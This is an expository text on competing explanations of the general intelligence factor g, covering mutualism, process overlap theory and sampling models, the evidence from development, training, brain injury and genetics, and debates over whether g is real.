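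In this model, a person's general score depends on a weighted sum of their limits, so one person may do well because of high limits for memory and another because of high limits for language. A high loading on g also does not show that an ability is a cause of the others. In one simulation, the ability that most strongly helped the others had the highest loading. When the team reversed the direction of all the help, that ability received the most help and still had the highest loading.

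Mutualism is easier to test than the sampling model. Under the sampling model, a test that measured only one element would not correlate with tests of other elements, whereas under mutualism the correlations would remain even with better tests, because the abilities themselves have become correlated. Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best way to refute their model would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. A strong general factor in infancy would also be a problem, because the abilities would not yet have had time to help each other. To explain why tests with higher loadings tend to be more heritable, some versions of the model have to let the genetic contributions to the limits correlate slightly, at about 0.01 to 0.09, which brings back a little of the common factor that the model was meant to replace.

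In 2019, Alexander Savi and colleagues proposed a related model in which the growing parts are individual facts and procedures instead of broad abilities. During development, pieces of knowledge connect to form a network, and connected pieces tend to be present or absent together. For instance, a child who knows how to add can more easily learn to multiply. The model produces the positive manifold and a hierarchy of factors, and can also explain why children who start ahead often pull further ahead. Each person has their own network, so two people can get the same score with different knowledge.

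### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway call their theory a modern sampling theory in a broad sense, but they identify executive processes as the elements that matter most. People use these processes to keep a goal in mind, ignore distractions and suppress an obvious but wrong response. Many kinds of test require them, whereas verbal or spatial processes matter mainly for verbal or spatial tests.

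One of their examples is the series 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the possible next numbers. Most people will think of 16, which is not on the list. They have to give up doubling and look for another rule, such as gaps that grow by two, which gives 14. A psychologist would probably class this as a numerical question, but the arithmetic is easy, and a puzzle made of shapes can require the same self-control.

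The theory draws on experiments by the British neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues. People watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen and had to read aloud the letters from one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign told them which side to watch from then on. Some people regularly ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Almost everyone who scored below 85 on a test of fluid ability did this, but very few of those who scored above 100 did. When the experimenters pointed out the errors after each trial, the same people could do the task. Deary, one of the theory's critics, had examined this task in a 2000 book and doubted that it measured what Duncan thought it did.

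In Thomson's model, contributions add up, so a strength in one place can make up for a weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this only within a domain, such as the verbal domain or the executive one. To answer a question correctly, a person has to pass every domain that the question involves:

P(correct) = the product, over domains, of 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

S = the sum, over the processes used in that domain, of a(θ − b)

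Here θ is the person's level on a process, b is how difficult the question is in that domain, and a is how sharply the chance of passing depends on ability.

A question might use one executive process and one verbal process, with a = 1 and b = 0 for both. Someone with an executive level of −2 and a verbal level of 3 has a 12% chance of passing the executive part and a 95% chance of passing the verbal part, so they answer correctly about 11% of the time. Even perfect verbal ability would raise this only to 12%. Someone at 0.5 on both processes, whose levels also add up to 1, answers correctly about 39% of the time. Specific skills therefore cannot make up for a weak executive process, which acts as a bottleneck.

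The bottleneck also implies that test scores should correlate more strongly in low-ability groups than in high-ability ones. Suppose every question on a long verbal test and a long spatial test needs the same executive process. Each person has a 60% or 90% chance of passing the verbal part of a verbal question and, independently, a 60% or 90% chance of passing the spatial part of a spatial question. In a low-ability group, half the people have an executive level of −2 and half have −1, so they pass the executive part 12% or 27% of the time. In a high-ability group, the levels are 2 and 3, and the chances are 88% and 95%. If all combinations are equally common, expected scores on the two tests correlate at about 0.76 in the low-ability group and 0.04 in the high-ability group.

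The example exaggerates, but it shows why the theory predicts stronger correlations at lower levels of ability. When most errors are executive, people who fail one test tend to fail the other for the same reason, but scores depend on specific skills once almost everyone passes the executive part. Kovacs and Conway use this to explain why g accounts for less of the variance among more able people. Deary and colleagues question how much this supports the theory, because they think the effect is fairly small, if it exists at all.

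### Whether executive processes are a general ability under another name

If every question drew on the same executive processes, the sum of those processes would be a single number for each person that affected every answer. It is hard to see how this would differ from a general ability. The theory therefore depends on different questions using different executive processes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a 2021 account of the theory, states that no single process is required by every question on every test.

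Tests can all correlate with one another even if no single process contributes to all of them. Suppose there are three independent processes, A, B and C, whose effects, for simplicity, add up. One test uses A and B, another uses B and C, and a third uses A and C. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so every correlation is 0.5, and a single factor with loadings of about 0.71 reproduces the correlations perfectly. Larger simulations of process overlap theory, with no single ability built in, have also produced scores that fit a hierarchy with a general factor at the top.

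So it matters whether executive processes are separate. Kovacs and Conway cite low correlations between different executive tests, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and generating random numbers. They also describe a study from 2000 in which Akira Miyake and colleagues identified three executive functions: switching between tasks, updating the contents of memory, and inhibiting dominant responses. However, these three correlated with one another. If executive processes all correlate positively, the theory must also explain those correlations, and one possible explanation is again a single common ability.

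Deary and colleagues argue that executive function and working memory are almost exactly g described in other terms, partly because researchers measure all three with the same sorts of tests. They compare process overlap theory to an earlier theory by Mike Anderson, in which specific abilities are like cassette tapes and a basic processing mechanism is like the player, so even a good tape sounds bad if the player is damaged. Another commentary argues the position in its title: *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016).

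A general ability would be needed for every mental task. Kovacs and Conway instead describe several shared processes. Most tasks need some of them, but no single process is needed for every task. This is a real difference, but the theory does not yet list the processes. Deary and colleagues complain that its main diagram shows executive processes as indistinguishable black dots, which makes it difficult to work out what would refute the theory.

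Process overlap theory makes some predictions that could fail. Verbal and spatial working memory should correlate more strongly among people of below-average ability than among people of above-average ability, and this difference should be larger for working memory than for simple short-term memory. A test's loading on g should also depend on how much the test involves particular brain areas, mainly in the frontal lobes, whereas under Thomson's model it should depend on the total amount of brain activity, wherever that occurs.

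Burgoyne (2022) says a psychological explanation of g should identify the processes involved, explain why some abilities are closer to g than others, and explain why certain tests form clusters. Thomson's bonds model does not identify any processes. Process overlap theory attempts all three tasks, but because it is more detailed, more of it could be wrong.

### Why correlations alone cannot decide

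Suppose sixteen tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. A general ability that accounts for half the variance of each test would produce this result. So would tests that each draw at random on half of a very large number of independent bonds, or sixteen abilities that help each other with a strength of about 0.05. Because all three models produce the same correlations, testing more people would only measure those correlations more precisely.

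Bartholomew and colleagues concluded that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between" Spearman's and Thomson's models, in a passage that Kovacs and Conway quote. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) shows how to fit Thomson's bonds model to test scores and estimate a person's mental capacity from them, but confirms that the two models are statistically indistinguishable. The result for mutualism is narrower. If all the abilities help each other equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as one factor with equal loadings. But if the abilities are arranged in a circle and each helps only its neighbours, no factor model is equivalent.

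The scores themselves may contain information that the correlations leave out. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* suggests a possible test, which is to look at the shape the scores form when each person is plotted as a point, with one axis for each of three tests. If one factor determined the scores and nothing else influenced them, all the points would lie on a straight line. Under Thomson's model, they could fill a cloud. But real scores also include measurement error and whatever is specific to each test, and these would turn the line into a cloud as well. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have looked instead at how abilities change as children develop, what happens after training or brain damage, and whether correlations differ between groups.

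The explanations could also be true together. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full account may need to include mutual help between processes, overlap between tests, and some processes that matter much more than others. Kovacs and Conway likewise leave room for mutualism and for general properties of the brain, such as the condition of its white matter (the fibres that connect its regions).

Independent bonds, abilities that help each other, and partly shared executive processes can each make all mental tests correlate. This refutes the argument that people must have a general ability because nothing else could explain the correlations, but it doesn't show that they lack one.

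## Studies that try to tell the explanations apart

Models that produce the same correlations can still predict different results when an ability grows, improves or is damaged. Researchers have tested these predictions by studying children, old people, training programmes, schools, patients with brain injuries, and DNA.

### Whether g grows stronger with age

If mutualism is right, g should account for more of the variance in older children than in younger ones. If a general ability is present from the start, there is no reason to expect an increase. Cattell's investment theory, in which people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge and skills, suggests a decrease, because children use it to learn different things. The sampling model makes no clear prediction, because it doesn't specify how many bonds tests share at each age.

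Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, measured the strength of g in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 as the share of the variance in total scores that g accounts for. This share rose slightly between the ages of 2.5 and about 10, but much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. More subtests give a higher share even if the abilities are the same. In the earlier example, g accounts for 86% of the variance in the total of ten tests, but it would account for only 75% with five.

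Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism. The data are strongest as evidence against a version in which the correlations build up during the school years. By age two and a half, a child's abilities have already had some time to strengthen each other, and the study compared different people at each age instead of following the same people.

Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed the same 17,979 American children over time. The children took up to seven rounds of tests in mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade. Loadings on g stayed about the same, while most loadings on factors for the specific subjects and skills increased. This doesn't fit well with mutualism, which predicts rising g loadings, or with the usual reading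 of investment theory, which predicts falling ones. Bardach and colleagues think investment theory should instead predict what they found, that children come to differ more in particular skills as they learn them. They also describe a review of 21 earlier studies, which found some signs of rising g loadings in adolescents and no clear trend in children.

The evidence conflicts on whether g strengthens in old age. Moodie, Corley and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life*, analysed data from 418 Scots born in 1936 who took 13 tests on five occasions between the ages of about 70 and 82. The share of variance that g accounted for rose at each retest, from 25% to 36%. But *Variations in cognitive abilities across the life course*, which used data from more than 40,000 people in the UK, found that g was about equally strong across most of adult life. That study compared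 people of different ages on five brief tests, so it might have missed a change that is visible only when the same people are retested.

Even if the correlations between abilities clearly increased in old age, that would not favour one explanation. Abilities would decline together if a single shared capacity failed, if they supported one another less, or if executive processes limited them more. *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* finds that one broad dimension accounts for much of the variation in how quickly different abilities decline, but acknowledges that many separate causes could produce it.

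### Whether one ability drives the growth of another

A more direct way to test mutualism is to measure two abilities, wait, and see whether a high level of one predicts growth in the other. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested vocabulary and matrix reasoning (choosing the piece that completes a pattern) in nearly 800 people aged 14 to 25. They retested more than 560 of them about a year and a half later. Leaving aside influences outside the model, they described each person's gain in reasoning as

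gain in reasoning = constant + β × initial reasoning + γ × initial vocabulary

and used the same equation, with the abilities swapped, for gains in vocabulary. Here β is usually negative, because people who start with high scores tend to gain less. The coupling, γ, shows whether people with larger vocabularies gain more in reasoning than others who started with the same reasoning score. Mutualism predicts positive coupling in both directions. Investment theory predicts it only from reasoning to vocabulary. If a general ability drives all the growth, neither ability should have a direct effect on the other.

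Kievit and colleagues found that higher scores in vocabulary and reasoning each predicted larger gains in the other, and the mutualism model fitted far better than the other two. The effects were modest, at 0.20 from vocabulary to reasoning gains and 0.14 in the other direction, or about 4% and 2% of the variance in gains. Their version of g was also very simple because they used only two tests. They thought it most likely that a general factor and mutualism operate together, with development amplifying differences already present in early childhood.

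Kievit, Hofman and Nation expected coupling to be stronger in younger children, whose abilities are changing faster. Their 2019 paper, *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, analysed data from 227 children tested at about 6, 7 and 8 years old. Coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was 0.33 in the first year and 0.45 in the second, and from reasoning to vocabulary it was 0.22 and 0.28. The researchers also simulated 1,000 sets of scores in which g alone drove the growth. Their method correctly selected the g model in 999 of them, so it does not always favour mutualism.

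*A comparison of latent variable (g-Factor) and mutualistic network models* (Hofman, 2024) used much larger samples from an online mathematics program, with about 12,000 pupils for counting and addition and about another 12,000 for multiplication and division. Fitting the data again required coupling. However, gains in the paired skills remained correlated after accounting for coupling, which could be due to g or to unmeasured skills. Counting and addition are also so closely related that few people would doubt that one helps with the other, whereas mutualism's more difficult claim is that quite different abilities help each other.

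Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, found no such effect. In a preregistered study, they tested 341 German pupils aged about 13 at the beginning and end of a school year. Neither fluid ability nor knowledge significantly predicted gains in the other. The pupils' relative standing hardly changed, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 between the two occasions after allowing for measurement error, so there was little change to predict. However, how much pupils enjoyed thinking did predict gains in fluid ability, and fluid ability predicted gains in that enjoyment. If this is right, abilities may grow together partly because of motivation.

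### Coupling or regression to the mean

A more serious objection to the positive results is that measurement error alone can make vocabulary appear to drive growth in reasoning. Suppose that nobody's reasoning changes between two tests, and that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8 instead of 1 only because of measurement error. Vocabulary scores correlate at 0.4 with each set, and every test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Two people both score 100 on the first reasoning test, but one has a vocabulary score of 130 and the other 70. The first person was probably a little unlucky on the reasoning test, and the second a little lucky, so our best guesses for their next reasoning scores are about 103 and 97. Vocabulary therefore predicts a change in reasoning scores even though neither person's reasoning has changed.

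Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, argue that this explains the 2017 result. In the data from that study, initial vocabulary had a direct effect of 0.203 on gains in reasoning. But people with larger vocabularies also tended to start with higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.374), and higher starting scores went with smaller gains (an effect of −0.602). Putting these together gives

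0.203 + 0.374 × (−0.602) = −0.022

so people with large vocabularies did not, on the whole, gain more in reasoning than anyone else. They gained more only in comparison with people who had started at the same level of reasoning.

That is a problem for mutualism but does not refute it. In the mutualism equations, growth slows as an ability nears its limit, so someone whose vocabulary has already improved their reasoning has less left to gain. A real benefit from vocabulary and the slowing of growth could cancel out in the same way as measurement error and regression to the mean.

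Sorjonen and colleagues also ran the analysis backwards in time. They argue that if vocabulary speeds up growth in reasoning, then among people who finish with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies should have started lower. Instead, these people had started slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. This check is not decisive, because the same pattern can appear when vocabulary has a real effect, if vocabulary and reasoning were correlated to begin with. For example, if later reasoning depends on earlier reasoning with a weight of 0.70 and on vocabulary with a weight of 0.15, and vocabulary and earlier reasoning correlate at 0.37, the backwards analysis still gives a small positive number, about 0.07.

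In 2026 Ren and colleagues reported that fluid intelligence and associative learning (forming and reorganising connections between pieces of information) strengthened each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. Only the type of model that Ren and colleagues had used suggested that either ability increased the other, and the effect was significant in only one direction. A model with no direct effects between the abilities also fitted very well, so several incompatible models can fit data from a sample of 160 children.

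The coupling studies therefore give mutualism some support, particularly because its prediction about younger children was correct. They cannot replace an experiment in which researchers raise one ability and check whether the others improve too.

### Training and schooling

The explanations differ in how far a gain from training should spread. If there is a single general ability, training that improved it would raise scores on every test, most of all on those with high g loadings. Under the sampling model or process overlap theory, training should raise scores on the tests that use the trained elements or processes. Under mutualism, a gain in one ability should eventually raise nearly all the others, but only slightly. In the sixteen-ability simulation, a change that raised one ability by six points would eventually raise each of the others by one point.

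Researchers have often tried to train working memory because so many tasks rely on it. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. People who had trained did better on other working memory tasks. Compared with control groups who did a different activity, they showed no convincing improvement in nonverbal reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. Owen, Hampshire and colleagues (2010), in *Putting brain training to the test*, had 11,430 people practise various tasks online for six weeks. They improved at the tasks they practised but not at others, even quite similar ones.

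These results suggest that computer games are unlikely to raise general intelligence, but they are weaker evidence about what g is. A general ability might exist and be hard to train. People might also learn tricks for a working memory task without improving the underlying process, in which case the results wouldn't count against process overlap theory. Mutualism describes growth over years of childhood, and the effects it predicts could be small. If training raised one ability by half a standard deviation and a sixth of that gain carried over to another, the second ability would rise by about 0.08 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need more than 2,000 people in each group to detect that reliably.

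School is a longer and broader intervention than any of these programmes. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Some of the data came from natural experiments, such as laws that made children stay in school longer. Each additional year of education raised IQ by about one to five points, depending on the type of study.

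However, an IQ is a total, so it can rise without any change in what the tests have in common. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined whether education is associated with improvements in general cognitive ability or in specific skills. They used data from about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a varied set of tests at about 70. After allowing for the score at 11, the best model linked education directly to some of the later tests, with no path through g. This is consistent with the pattern Bardach and colleagues found in American schoolchildren, of growing differences in particular subjects and steady g loadings.

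This result favours accounts with many abilities, because people can improve some of them without improving a general one. It supports mutualism less clearly, because if the abilities that school improves greatly helped all the others, the benefit should have spread more widely by age 70.

### Brain injury and brain imaging

An injury can show which parts of the brain a task requires, whereas a scan shows only which parts are active. If g depended only on how many small elements a test used, and those elements were spread evenly through the brain, the size of an injury would matter more than its location. A general ability could depend on one region, on a network, or on some property of the whole brain. Under process overlap theory, injuries should matter most in areas that serve executive processes.

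Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, studied 241 patients with damage to particular parts of the brain. They calculated a g score for each patient from a standard intelligence test. For each small part of the brain, they then compared the scores of patients with and without damage there. Low scores were associated with damage to a limited set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes and to the white matter that connects them. Gläscher and colleagues suggested that general intelligence depends on connections between regions that deal with verbal, spatial, working memory and executive tasks. Such a network could supply one general capacity, or it could link several separate processes, so that damage to the connections disrupts many of them.

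John Duncan, whose experiments on neglected instructions helped inspire process overlap theory, has used brain scans to identify a similar set of areas. These parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, which he calls the multiple-demand network, become more active during many different kinds of demanding task. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), including Duncan, tested the network's importance in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex*. Among 80 patients, the amount of damage within the network predicted how much fluid intelligence they had lost, while damage elsewhere mattered much less. Thomson never said where in the brain his bonds were, but this result is hard to reconcile with bonds scattered evenly across it.

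The scans themselves are weaker evidence about g. An area that is active in every task may, like the cars' identical engines, be necessary for every task without producing any correlations. An area that looks uniform on a scan may also contain different groups of cells that do different jobs.

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), Hampshire, Highfield and colleagues tried to divide the network. They scanned 16 people doing 12 tasks and found that the activity separated into two parts, one more involved in short-term memory and the other in reasoning. They also analysed the scores of about 44,600 people who had done the same tasks online and found three factors, for short-term memory, reasoning and verbal ability. They argued that scores on different tasks correlate mainly because most tasks use more than one of these systems, and that a single general factor is unnecessary. Their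 account is close to a sampling model with a few large elements.

Their critics replied that the data did not support this. Ashton, Lee and Visser (2014), in *Higher-order g versus blended variable models of mental ability*, reanalysed the correlations between the tasks and found that a model with g above several correlated abilities fitted better than one in which the abilities were independent and each task could use more than one. Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014), in *A comment on "Fractionating Intelligence" and the peer review process*, objected, among other things, that only sixteen people were scanned. That is enough to show which areas a task tends to activate but far too few to study how people differ. The brain may well divide the work as Hampshire and colleagues describe, but that would not tell us whether people who are good at one part tend to be good at the others.

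### Selective deficits and savants

Some injuries destroy one ability and leave others almost intact. Henry Molaison (H.M.) had parts of both temporal lobes removed in 1953 to treat epilepsy, and afterwards could form almost no lasting memories of events. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions*, reported that his IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 after it. His intelligence test score evidently did not depend on the kind of memory he had lost.

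An adult case like Molaison's does not count against mutualism, because his abilities had already had 27 years to develop. Injuries in childhood are a better test. Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues (1997), in *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory*, described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged, one at birth, one at age 4 and one at age 9. They could not reliably remember what had happened during the day, but all three attended mainstream schools and had speech, literacy and factual knowledge in the low average to average range. At least some abilities can develop fairly well without reliable memory for daily events, which seems important for learning.

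Language may be different. Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury (2022), in *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non-verbal reasoning in children*, followed 501 English children from about age 8, including 129 with a language disorder, and retested as many as they could at about 11 and 13. They measured how many spoken words the children understood and how well they copied patterns with coloured blocks. Coupling was positive in both directions, between 0.17 and 0.33, and equally strong in children with and without a language disorder. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that poor language holds back other abilities, so impairments of language alone should be rare.

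Their average scores give this only partial support. Children with a language disorder were about 0.8 standard deviations behind the others on the block test at age 8, 0.7 behind at 11 and 0.9 behind at 13. If poor language were steadily slowing the growth of their nonverbal reasoning, we would expect the gap to widen more clearly. However, only 55 of these children took the last test because the pandemic closed schools. Griffiths and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which poor readers showed no coupling from reading to IQ, which might explain why some people have dyslexia and no other difficulty.

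Savants show the opposite pattern, with one ability far above the rest. *The Mind of a Savant* (Smith and Tsimpli, 1995) describes Christopher, who could read and communicate in some 15 to 20 languages but scored poorly on nonverbal intelligence tests and could not look after himself. Cases like his show that outstanding skill in one area does not always require high general ability. They are compatible with the positive manifold, which is a tendency with many exceptions. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve, about one in a hundred people who are two standard deviations below average on one will be at least one standard deviation above average on the other. Savants are more extreme than that, but researchers write about them because they are so unusual.

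### Genetic evidence

If genes affect mental abilities through a general capacity, a DNA variant that influences that capacity would affect every test roughly in proportion to the test's loading on g. In a sampling model, each variant would influence some of the elements that tests draw on, and tests would share genetic influences because they share elements. Under mutualism, a variant could act on one ability and indirectly affect others, because abilities influence each other.

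de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, looked for a general factor in the DNA of participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They had scores on seven tests, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people taking each one. From these they estimated genetic correlations, which are high when the variants that go with better scores on one test also tend to go with better scores on another. All the genetic correlations were positive, from about 0.14 to 0.87, with an average of 0.53. The ordinary correlations between test scores averaged only 0.23, partly because the tests were short and measurement error lowers ordinary correlations.

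Across seven cognitive tests, a single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in each test. The share was only 9% for reaction time, but 95% for a test in which people join numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on). These percentages cover genetic variance alone; ordinary g accounted for 26.5% of all the variance in the same tests. In a separate Scottish sample of 6,950 people, who took four different tests, the average genetic correlation between tests was 0.52.

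The researchers also found 30 places in the genome associated with the genetic factor, and checked whether each one's effects on the seven tests followed the pattern expected if it acted through g. In 27 cases there was no significant mismatch. One of the three exceptions was a variant in APOE, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. It was associated with most of the tests in about the expected way, but not with verbal and numerical reasoning, where scores in this sample change little with age.

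This check comes closer to separating the explanations than the genetic correlations do. In the sixteen-ability simulation, a variant that acted on one ability would affect that ability six times as much as any other, so a large enough study should detect the mismatch. A variant that acted on many abilities would be much harder to distinguish from one that acted through g. A real mismatch may also be too small to reach significance in the available data. De la Fuente and colleagues say that the cause of the positive manifold cannot be determined from their findings.

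Genetic correlations can arise without shared biology. If people who are good at one thing tend to have children with people who are good at another, the children will tend to inherit variants for both. *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates* (Border et al., 2022) showed that such mating can account for a substantial part of the genetic correlations between some traits. The UK Biobank participants in the study of the seven tests were all of European ancestry, so that study's results may not apply to other populations.

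### One general factor from above and one from below

*More than just 1 g* (2026) combines two of the explanations by proposing two general factors. The first is a real cause of test performance and is closely tied to fluid ability. The second arises when influences on separate tests overlap, and is associated mainly with crystallised ability. It would summarise those influences without causing anything. The proposal is meant to resolve the paradox that crystallised tests often have the highest g loadings.

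The proposal draws on a data set with 66 subtests and 3,927 young people aged 6 to 18. Crystallised tests had an average g loading of 0.71, and fluid tests 0.66. A network analysis then linked any two tests whose correlation was strong enough. Among 12 crystallised tests, 97% of the possible links were present, compared with 55% among 12 fluid tests. This difference follows almost automatically from the loadings, although *More than just 1 g* presents it as a strong test of the theory. Dividing each average g loading by the broad ability's own loading on g (0.81 for crystallised and 0.99 for fluid) gives typical loadings of 0.88 and 0.67 on the broad abilities. Pairs of crystallised tests should therefore correlate at about 0.77 and pairs of fluid tests at about 0.44, whether there are two general factors or one.

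The genetic evidence is more relevant but weak. In four data sets, the researchers estimated how strongly a genetic general factor affected each test directly, without going through the ordinary g factor. The direct effects were larger for crystallised tests than for fluid ones in three of the four, but the average difference was only 0.04. In one data set, 14 of the 20 direct effects were positive. The paper gives the probability of this by chance as 0.037, but that is the probability of exactly 14 heads in 20 coin tosses. The relevant probability is that of 14 or more, which is 0.058.

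Direct genetic effects on separate tests would be unsurprising under most theories, since tests have their own specific influences. To show that these effects together form another general factor, researchers would need to find the same pattern in new data, with someone else deciding which tests count as crystallised.

| Design | Main finding | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Age trends | g changes little during childhood; studies of old age conflict | Counts against mutualism building up most of the correlations during the school years |
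| Tracking two abilities over time | Each often predicts gains in the other among people with the same starting score | Mutualism, though regression to the mean may explain some or all of it |
| Training | Gains rarely spread beyond similar tasks | Specific skills, but compatible with a general ability that is hard to train |
| Schooling | IQ rises, apparently through particular skills | Many abilities |
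| Brain injury and imaging | A frontal and parietal network matters for many demanding tasks | Process overlap or a general ability, over elements spread evenly through the brain |
| Selective deficits and savants | One ability can be far below or above the others | Partly separate abilities, which all the main theories allow |
| DNA | Many variants are associated with several abilities at once | A broad shared influence, with its mechanism undecided |

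## What kind of thing the general factor is

Studies of training, brain injury and DNA have not settled why mental tests correlate, partly because "g exists" can mean two things. Realists mean that people have some property, in differing amounts, that causes their scores. Others mean only that one number summarises the scores well, as a price index summarises prices. A price index is real, in that it can rise by 3% or be reported wrongly, but it doesn't cause the prices it summarises.

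### The case for a real property

Spearman suggested that g was a kind of mental energy, but he also warned that it was only a statistical construct. Jensen wavered too. He held that g reflects only differences between people, yet in interviews published in 2002 he treated a person's g as a cause of their later success at work. Borsboom and three colleagues compared these statements in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* and found it hard to tell what the leading researchers believed.

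The best argument for realism is that very different tests seem to measure the same g, which Spearman called the indifference of the indicator. In the Minnesota study, the general factors of the three batteries correlated almost perfectly. Similarly, when mercury, gas and electrical thermometers give the same reading, the obvious explanation is that they are all measuring a real temperature.

However, the general factors from different batteries could agree just as closely without a general ability. Suppose that every test in two batteries draws on a random half of the same thousand bonds. Any two tests then correlate at about 0.5, whether they come from the same battery or from different ones. Dividing the average correlation between the batteries by the average correlation within them gives an estimate of about 1 for the correlation between the two general factors.

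Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden gave a different argument in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). Suppose John does better than Jane on a battery of tests, and a psychologist concludes that he has more g. The statistical theory behind the tests implies that this conclusion could be false, and it gives the probability of that error. But such an error is possible only if there is a fact about which of them has more g. If g were just a weighted total of these scores, the only possible mistake would be in the arithmetic, and every battery would have its own g.

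Opponents of realism can answer that a test score could be wrong even without a common cause. Statisticians can misjudge inflation because they record the prices of only some goods, and their error is the gap between their index and one that covers everything on sale. Similarly, a test score could misstate how well a person would do, on average, across all mental tests, although somebody has to decide what counts as a mental test.

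Borsboom and colleagues also warn that a factor model can fit the data perfectly even if the factor does not exist. A model with one continuous factor can produce the same correlations as a model in which people come in two types. Suppose the types are equally common, their averages differ on every test by twice the standard deviation within each type, and no two tests correlate within a type. Across the whole population, every pair of tests would then correlate at 0.5, and factor analysis would find a general factor with loadings of about 0.71. The correlations alone could not rule out the two types, though nobody thinks people come in two such types, since their total scores would form two separate humps.

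### Which way the arrows point

Psychologists draw these models as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The arrows run from g to the tests in a reflective model, where the scores reflect g, and from the tests to g in a formative model, where the scores form it. The standard example of a formative variable is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, but their status can't be increased first to cause a pay rise.

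The two models have different implications for raising someone's g. Under the reflective model, raising g by one standard deviation should raise the score on a test with a loading of 0.8 by 0.8 standard deviations, and the score on a test with a loading of 0.4 by 0.4. Under the formative model, the only way to raise g is to raise some of the scores, and the other scores need not change.

Suppose a tutor raises a child's vocabulary score by one standard deviation. If the battery has ten tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5, the child's total rises by about 0.13 standard deviations, or two IQ points. On the formative view, the child's g has risen by that amount, whereas on the reflective view it has not, and the IQ score has become a slightly worse measure of it. The Scottish finding that education improved particular skills directly, rather than through g, should therefore disappoint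 only people who hold the reflective view.

Kovacs and Conway defend the formative view in *What Is IQ?* (2019). They argue that explaining good test scores by high g is like explaining a person's income and degree by their high socioeconomic status. They still accept that narrower abilities, such as verbal ability, may cause scores, and they think IQ is useful for prediction. They also think it is not arbitrary, because varied test batteries produce the same general factor.

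A formative model does not explain the positive manifold, though, because an index does not require its components to correlate. Socioeconomic status, for example, would still be a usable index if income and education were unrelated. Kovacs and Conway therefore need process overlap theory to explain why scores on different mental tests correlate.

The method used to calculate g does not settle what g is. Some researchers calculate it as the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. Borsboom (2006) points out that a principal component is formative, meaning that the scores determine it as numbers determine their sum, so it cannot cause the scores. Other researchers fit a reflective factor model, in which g causes the scores. The two methods usually give very similar numbers, so people can agree about who has more g even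 if they disagree completely about what it is.

### Gould's charge of reification

To reify something is to treat an abstraction as a thing. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this the central charge of *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), his widely read history of mental measurement. He accused Spearman and Burt of turning a mathematical axis into an object with a place in the brain, a degree of heritability and a single value for each person.

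Gould had two main arguments. The first was that correlations do not reveal their causes. People might do well on most tests because they were born with an advantage, or because they had good schools, enough food and books at home, and g would look the same either way. Second, Thurstone could make the general factor disappear by rotating the axes, so Gould asked how g could be real if it depended on where the analyst put them.

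John Carroll, who devised the three-level hierarchy of abilities, replied to Gould in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (1995). He agreed that factors are not physical things, but denied that factor analysts generally thought they were. He regarded a factor as a source of variance, and the claim that it causes anything as a hypothesis to be tested with other evidence. He also argued that Gould was wrong to present heredity and environment as contradictory explanations, because both contribute to ability.

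Carroll's argument about rotation was stronger than Gould's. Gould pictured each test as an arrow, so the correlation between two tests is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Tests that correlate at 0.5, for example, are 60 degrees apart. Rotating the axes doesn't change that angle, so it cannot remove a positive correlation. Gould knew that Thurstone had later accepted a higher-level general factor, but dismissed it as "merely a fancier way" of reporting that the tests correlate positively. He also wrote that this factor rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests, whereas Carroll estimated that it accounts for about half of the variance that a typical test shares with others.

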